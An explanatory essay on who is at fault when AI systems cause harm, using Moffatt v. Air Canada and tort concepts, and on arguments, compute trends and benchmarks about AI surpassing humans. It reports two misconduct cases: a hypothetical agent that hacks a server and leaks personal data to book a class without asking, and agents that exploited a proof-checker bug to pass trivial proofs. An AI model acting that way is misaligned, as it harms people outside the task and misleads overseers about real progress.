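# Why AI is expected to surpass human intelligence, and who is at fault when such systems cause harm

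## What does it mean to be at fault, and how is that different from being liable?

A person is at fault when they fail to act as they should have and others can fairly blame them for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it may or may not require fault. Much of the argument over who answers for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems depends on these two ideas. Many researchers, companies and members of the public expect AI to become more intelligent than humans, and the question would be harder to settle for a system more capable than its makers.

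A Canadian dispute over an airline ticket shows how fault differs from liability. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket date. This was wrong, and a page linked in the same reply gave the correct rule, which was that customers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

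Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline representative had by then admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". Air Canada still argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That wording is his, though it has since circulated as the airline's. He called the argument "a remarkable submission", found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, so it carries little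 weight as precedent.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings, so both the chatbot and Air Canada can correctly be called responsible for Moffatt's loss. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated these meanings in 1968 with a story that Deborah G. Johnson quotes in full in *Responsibility*. A sea captain was responsible for his passengers, meaning that their safety was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him sane, and so responsible for his actions. The courts found him legally responsible for the deaths.

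Later writers divide responsibility in different ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, while *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) lists six kinds. For harm that machines do, it helps most to separate causing the harm, deserving blame for it, having to explain it and having to pay for it.

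Causing harm is the easiest to establish, since a thing need only be one cause among others. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions. The chatbot's wrong answer, Moffatt's trust in it and the airline's refusal to refund the difference were together enough to produce the loss, and without the wrong answer the other two would not have been enough. But Moffatt's trust passes the same test, and nobody would blame Moffatt. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, and breaks a tube of poison. She causes her colleagues' deaths but is not to blame for them, as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

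Blame therefore requires more than causing harm. According to Porter and colleagues, the person must also have been able to choose differently and to foresee the result, and must have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The tribunal did not look for such a person. Somebody presumably decided how far to check the chatbot's answers, but the ruling does not identify anyone, and the tribunal did not need to do so to decide on a refund.

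Having to explain one's actions is a milder demand than being held culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability from moral accountability, a duty to give others one's reasons, whether or not they mean to blame anyone. In their example, a doctor who uses an AI system cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The doctor may have done nothing wrong and still owe the patient an explanation. Air Canada also explained itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was and never explained why a customer should have trusted one part of its website over another.

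A person can be legally required to pay for harm that someone else did. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, notes that the party that pays need not have helped cause the harm. Criminal punishment depends more on blame. Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, although some regulatory offences do not require a guilty state of mind.

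### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise, and the knowledge condition is that they knew or should have known what might follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the usual view is that each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this pairing back at least to Aristotle.

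In an example from Johnson, a driver has a heart attack and her car runs a stop sign. Although she causes the crash, she may not be to blame for it, because she had no control over the car. But Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to hold a driver responsible if she has epilepsy, knows that she could have a seizure at any time and drives anyway, because she freely chose to drive.

Some philosophers deny that control requires the ability to act otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides by himself to do something, while another man, Black, stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics reply that the story depends on how Black can be certain beforehand of what Jones will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's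 *Moral Responsibility* explains. This dispute matters little for ordinary accidents. The driver having a heart attack has an excuse on either view, since she is not acting for any reason.

The knowledge condition fails in a different kind of accident. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control over pressing the button, but he did not know it would start a treadmill. His ignorance excuses him only if he is not to blame for it. If he had thrown away his employer's instructions or not bothered to read a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he should have known and that his ignorance does not excuse him.

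Some hold that to be at fault, a person must have expected the particular kind of injury that occurred. Others hold that it is enough to have expected that someone might get hurt. The difference matters for AI because a company that releases a system able to act on its own can usually foresee that something will go wrong, but often cannot foresee what.

Air Canada, by contrast, could foresee that an automated system would sometimes misstate a fare rule, and it could correct the system, which its representative told Moffatt it planned to do.

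### Negligence and strict liability

Moffatt won on negligence, a form of legal fault that means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. In common-law countries such as Canada, England and the United States, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Because the case concerned a misleading statement, Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on it. The tribunal found that Moffatt had, because a customer has no reason to know that one section of a website is accurate and another is not. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but its decision discusses no evidence of how the airline had tested the chatbot, so it gives little idea of how much testing would have been enough.

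Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose a construction crew blasts rock with dynamite. The crew measures the charge, covers the rock with heavy mats and closes the road, but a stone still flies over the fence and does $10,000 of damage to a house. The homeowner gets nothing under a negligence rule, because the crew took reasonable care, but the crew pays the $10,000 under strict liability. If the crew had left off the mats to save time, it would pay under both rules.

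Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to blasting and negligence to driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), a blaster has a duty not to injure anyone by blasting, while a driver has a duty only not to injure anyone by driving carelessly. Strict liability still involves some foresight. Under the American rule described in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, it covers "abnormally dangerous" activities, and one requirement is that the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk. The danger of blasting must be foreseeable, even if no one could have predicted where a particular stone would land. The scope of strict liability also varies by country. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability* reports that French law gives it a broad scope, English law is far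 more reluctant, and German law lies somewhere between.

Economists multiply the cost of an injury by its probability to get the expected injury, and consider it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than that. If the expected injury is $100, a careful person buys a $90 precaution but not a $110 one. Strict liability leads to the same purchases, because it makes sense to spend $90, but not $110, to avoid an expected bill of $100. The rules differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen, which is the victim under negligence and the injurer under strict liability. Many theorists object that this approach equates reasonable risks with rational ones, regardless of who benefits and who gets hurt. The calculation also requires a probability, which is easier to estimate for dynamite than for a new kind of machine.

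A person can be negligent in law without being morally at fault, because courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person, whatever the defendant's own abilities. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the leading case, about a farmer whose hayrick was at risk of catching fire. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best and still held him liable. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. defended this approach in 1881, arguing that a man's accidents are just as troublesome to his neighbours even if he was born clumsy and heaven makes allowances for him.

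The farmer had an excuse, meaning a reason not to blame him for falling short. An excuse of that kind removes moral blame but not liability, whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. A justification shows that the conduct was reasonable after all, so it defeats a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim.

### From chatbots to AI agents

Air Canada's chatbot could only supply information, and it did harm because a person acted on that information. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Large language models, the AI systems behind most current chatbots, can work as agents once they have access to tools and services. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, describes how agents now book and buy things, move money and edit companies' databases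 without anyone approving each step.

The developer is the company that builds the model, the deployer is the company that puts it into service, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada was the deployer and Moffatt was the user, and the decision does not name a developer. The chain is often longer. The Business Times adds the firms that build tools around the model, run the platform or host it in the cloud, each of which controls only a part. It also adds outsiders who may get hurt though they never agreed to any of it.

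Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked a group of lawyers to study such cases. In one example from their discussions, a user tells her agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information. In its recorded reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally check with her first, but concludes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

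The user asked for a place in a class. The deployer could have restricted what the agent could reach, but may not have imagined a break-in. The developer had never heard of the server. All of them might have foreseen that an agent would sometimes overstep, but it is much less clear that any of them should have foreseen this break-in. The agent cannot take the blame instead because, as IMDA (2026) notes, it is not a legal person and nobody can meaningfully hold it accountable. Either someone in the chain must bear the loss, or it stays with the people whose data leaked.

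In this example, a competent engineer could have recognised the break-in and stopped it. An engineer might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all tasks. The farmer lost his case because a reasonable farmer would have done better. If no developer could have predicted or prevented what a machine did, that comparison doesn't show that anyone was at fault. Strict liability could still make someone pay, but blame assumes that a person could foresee and direct what happened. When a machine is more capable than its makers, there may be no such person, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

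## Why would AI become more intelligent than humans?

Whether AI will surpass human intelligence depends partly on the threshold used. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes superintelligence (ASI) from a lower level, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks.

To count as superintelligent, an AI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. It would also have to do this in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with newer tools they could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the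 Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is not superintelligent because it can only play Go. A system that matched human experts at everything without exceeding them would also fall short of superintelligence.

Both levels are points on a continuous scale. Genewein and colleagues base this scale on the Legg-Hutter score, a system's average performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate this score, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular system has reached AGI. It is useful mainly as a reminder that the scale continues well past human ability.

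### Is human ability a ceiling?

There is no obvious reason why machines should stop improving at the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence.

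Digital systems have several advantages over brains, and these grow as computers improve. According to Genewein and colleagues, current language models can take in several books within seconds, and extra hardware can speed up their processing. They have memorised large parts of the internet and could have far more working memory than a person. Engineers can also move a program to a better computer, pause it, restore it from a backup, or copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Training another surgeon takes years, but a company that wants another copy of an AI system only needs another computer. Identical copies can share the numerical adjustments through which they learn, so each benefits from the others' experience.

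A superintelligence would still have limits, but we can infer little from these limits about what it could do in practice. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Many experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and so does building things. There are problems that no program can solve, and others that would take any computer too long. Yet chess programs easily beat the best human players, even though no computer will play provably perfect chess because there are far too many possible games to check.

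Digital systems also have some disadvantages. Brains may use energy more efficiently, since they don't have to convert everything into digital form. Neil Lawrence, whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, argues that people think in deep abstractions partly because they communicate slowly. Someone who can say only a few words per second has to work out what matters, which machines that exchange huge amounts of data may never need to do.

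A related objection is that AI systems might be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

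This thought experiment is a weaker objection than it looks. People took more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, and they had new instruments and measurements. AI systems have also begun to prove open conjectures, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, though one can argue that the systems were exploring concepts people had supplied. Even if no single system could come up with new concepts, a very large number of fast copies might still outperform a research field, because much research consists of working out the consequences of existing ideas.

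### How much more computing power will there be?

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training larger models on more data, which takes more computing power, or compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to estimate how fast compute is growing. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much compute to get the same result. One measure of this efficiency is the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

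Together these give the growth in effective compute, which counts a threefold gain in efficiency as equivalent to three times the hardware:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 to be cautious. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of an AI system a company can run today, it could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. The unrounded figures show how much each trend would contribute.

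| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 times | about 58 times |
| More spending | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| All three | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |

Spending cannot grow this fast for ten years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). If that sum grew 9,500-fold by 2036, Alphabet alone would spend almost $2 quadrillion that year, well over ten times the world's current annual economic output.

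The other two trends, better hardware and better algorithms, would still matter a great deal if spending stopped growing. Together they cut the cost of a given task by a factor of 4.5 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to four. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford to do what only the richest companies can do with AI now, even if the best systems never improved. Costs could fall even faster, since some researchers estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year rather than three.

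More compute does not necessarily bring proportionally more ability. A program that searches for an answer by trying every option soon runs out of compute, because the number of options multiplies with each step. Good programs need a way to rule out options without trying them, and extra hardware does not by itself provide one.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, compute grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds one point to a system's ability, ten billion times as much compute adds only ten points. Thorstad also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. This is about a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers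 have become 33 million times more intelligent.

How much Thorstad's evidence matters depends on how one measures ability. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead always means expected odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains points steadily multiplies its odds of winning. Steady gains were also enough to take chess programs past every human player. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that ability will grow as fast as compute, but no reason to expect ability to level off below the human level.

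### Could AI improve itself?

The argument so far depends on people continuing to find better algorithms. The statistician Good (1965) suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines would take over this work. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. Chalmers argues that if people designed this machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The new machine can do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

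Good wrongly expected such a machine by 2000, but he also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading models run on artificial neural networks. He wrote of the machines that would come later, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This matters for the knowledge condition for blame, because a developer whose AI designs the next AI might not know how the new system works, although the developer would know that it was releasing something it did not understand.

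Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

He defines superintelligence differently from Google DeepMind, as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He also makes an exception for anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to go ahead.

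The case for the second premise is that people can usually improve the methods they use to build AI. If a learning algorithm produces a system as intelligent as a human, a better algorithm or more training should produce a more intelligent one. Simulating a human brain on a computer would be an exception, because a more accurate simulation would be no smarter than the original. Chalmers thinks the simulated brains could still help find a method that people can improve.

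The third premise is more doubtful. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. If the process starts at the human level, the 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as a human. But if the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, AI would never get more than about 21% above its starting level.

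Chalmers thinks this second pattern is less likely. He argues that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only somewhat more design ability than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it does not show the same pattern would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

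Thorstad's main objection is that an intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. World population also seemed to grow like this for a while. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth slowed instead.

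Thorstad expects AI research to slow for similar reasons. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research. By the end, a given amount of research achieved an eighteenth of what it once had. Bottlenecks would also limit progress. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work on a new system instantly, but the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole job would be only ten times faster.

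Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but think AI might make up for it. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, but if the cost of running AI systems falls fourfold each year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers on the same budget after about two years. The extra AI researchers would speed up only the thinking, since they would still have to wait for experiments and new chips.

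Thorstad is also arguing against a narrow claim, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. Even if he is entirely right, AI could still surpass humans at a slower pace.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now have some evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, because their own models do part of it. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI research. According to the article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) on the technology site ixbt.com, AI had written more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. People also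 remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

The finding is based on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, about 30% faster than the previous rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company could therefore have missed a real speed-up of about that size, though probably not an explosion. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

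At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was behind the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

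The two accounts may not conflict, because Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, between them, and people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a model that helps programmers to one that designs its successor alone. The October report is still the better evidence because it includes measurements. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would keep humans overseeing the process out of concern about losing control, so the company could hardly claim afterward that a loss of control was unforeseeable.

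Writing code is also easier than having good research ideas, and Good's argument requires machines that can do both. According to the October report, the share of code changes that Google DeepMind handed over entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. That is a clear gain in coding, but not evidence that AI can find the better methods an intelligence explosion would need. Argon also solved only about half the tasks in one of the company's internal tests.

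If AI does become good at inventing algorithms, the effect could be large. According to figures from Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms already add more to effective compute each year than better hardware or higher spending does. A laboratory can improve an algorithm without waiting for a new chip factory, which removes one of Thorstad's bottlenecks. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and Genewein and colleagues expect the experiments to keep getting larger, so even a company with a million AI researchers would have to choose which experiments to run.

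In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger than it is for AI's self-improvement to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Four routes to superintelligence

An intelligence explosion is only one way AI might get from the human level to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could all happen at once and speed each other up.

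Companies could keep training larger models with more compute and data. But they may run out of good text to train on later this decade, and the cost could outgrow the income from AI. Models can produce new training data, but a model trained carelessly on its own output tends to get worse. Synthetic data works better when it can be checked or when it comes from simulations. Even with enough chips, moving data between them can take up a growing share of computing time.

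Researchers could also find fundamentally better methods. Genewein and colleagues consider today's models weak at continual learning, reliable planning and very long tasks. Many researchers are working on these problems, and some solutions may fit into current systems. A more radical change is almost impossible to forecast. It might also be expensive to recognise, because its value may become clear only at a very large scale.

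AI systems might also surpass humans by working together in large numbers, as people do in companies. Millions of copies of a human-level system might outperform tens of thousands of experts, even if no single copy was a genius. They could exchange information much faster than people, so they might need fewer layers of management. But larger groups take more effort to coordinate, and some problems are hard to divide. Human groups also benefit from members with different skills, and it isn't clear how far copies of one model can do the same.

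The remaining route is self-improvement. AI systems can rewrite their own code, produce better training data for their successors, or specialise and use the resources they save to grow further. A narrow version of this already works. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself millions of times, without any human games, and beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. But there is no test of general intelligence as clear as winning a game of Go, particularly for systems that are better than the people who would have to grade them.

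Without a reliable test, a system can appear to improve when it is only getting better at passing the test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that allowed agents to replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents adopted the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. To anyone counting completed proofs, the agents would have seemed to be getting better at mathematics.

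People could also deliberately slow progress on any of these routes, for example after a serious accident. In 2010, Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to superintelligence were a lack of will to build it or active efforts to prevent it. Genewein and colleagues think a deliberate slowdown is plausible but warn that economic and military competition could override it.

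## How close is AI to surpassing humans, and who doubts that it will?

By late 2026 AI had overtaken human experts in parts of mathematics, but it still failed most long professional assignments and sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture, so no single number describes how close it is to human ability. Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans at everything range from a year or two away to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they answer different questions.

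### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the best-known open questions in mathematics.

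On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to 372 more math problems that no human had solved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and that an average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with its public models. The agents therefore solved about 9% of the problems. The blogger Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts 90 of the solved problems among the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

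Only 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic, and OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts that lacked such code. The release contained only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

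Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. AI has come closer in mathematics than anywhere else to Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, which is to outperform an entire research field. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones.

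### Professional work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost six projects in ten.

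Scores are lower when the AI has to find out for itself what matters. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx, with assignments in eleven fields and a default limit of eight hours for each. In one, the model works on a simulated private equity deal and has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so the 12% partly reflects what companies allow their models to do, but the filters do not explain the zeros in finance and law.

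AI models are also weak at business judgment. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that European executives face, even the strongest models solved barely half of the easiest questions, and qualified human experts did far better.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon".

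*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

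A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and that an experienced employee would often be much quicker. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite right answer. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do two days of any office job.

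Critics have attacked the measure itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the human sample is small and biased and the tasks are contrived. For instance, mistakes rarely have consequences, and the tasks never involve working with anyone else. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that equal proportional increases in task length differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

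The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

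METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

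Data from inside AI companies shows how much real working conditions affect AI performance. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

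Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. Naam's estimate is plausible. In OpenAI's data, success drops by about 11 percentage points when task length doubles. If the same slope holds for shorter tasks, agents would reach 80% at about 20 minutes. So the benchmark greatly overstates how long a researcher can leave an agent alone, but OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

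### Mistakes on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tested whether AI can reliably do things that most people find easy. One of their 544 questions is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers every question several times.

The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%. Each of the five could solve every group at least once in four tries, so they had the necessary ability but used it inconsistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

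These figures overstate how often AI fails at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Small error rates still matter for an AI agent, which may take dozens of steps without anyone checking them. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

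The gap is much larger for tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 problems (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Companies have since released stronger models, but some of the six were already excellent at coding and reasoning.

### What experts forecast

Some AI risk researchers now expect very rapid change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario AI 2027, who now thinks an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra of METR says some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones describes these researchers as a small circle whose premises many others dispute, and adds that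 most of them think the worst dangers are a few years away.

Much of the recent alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

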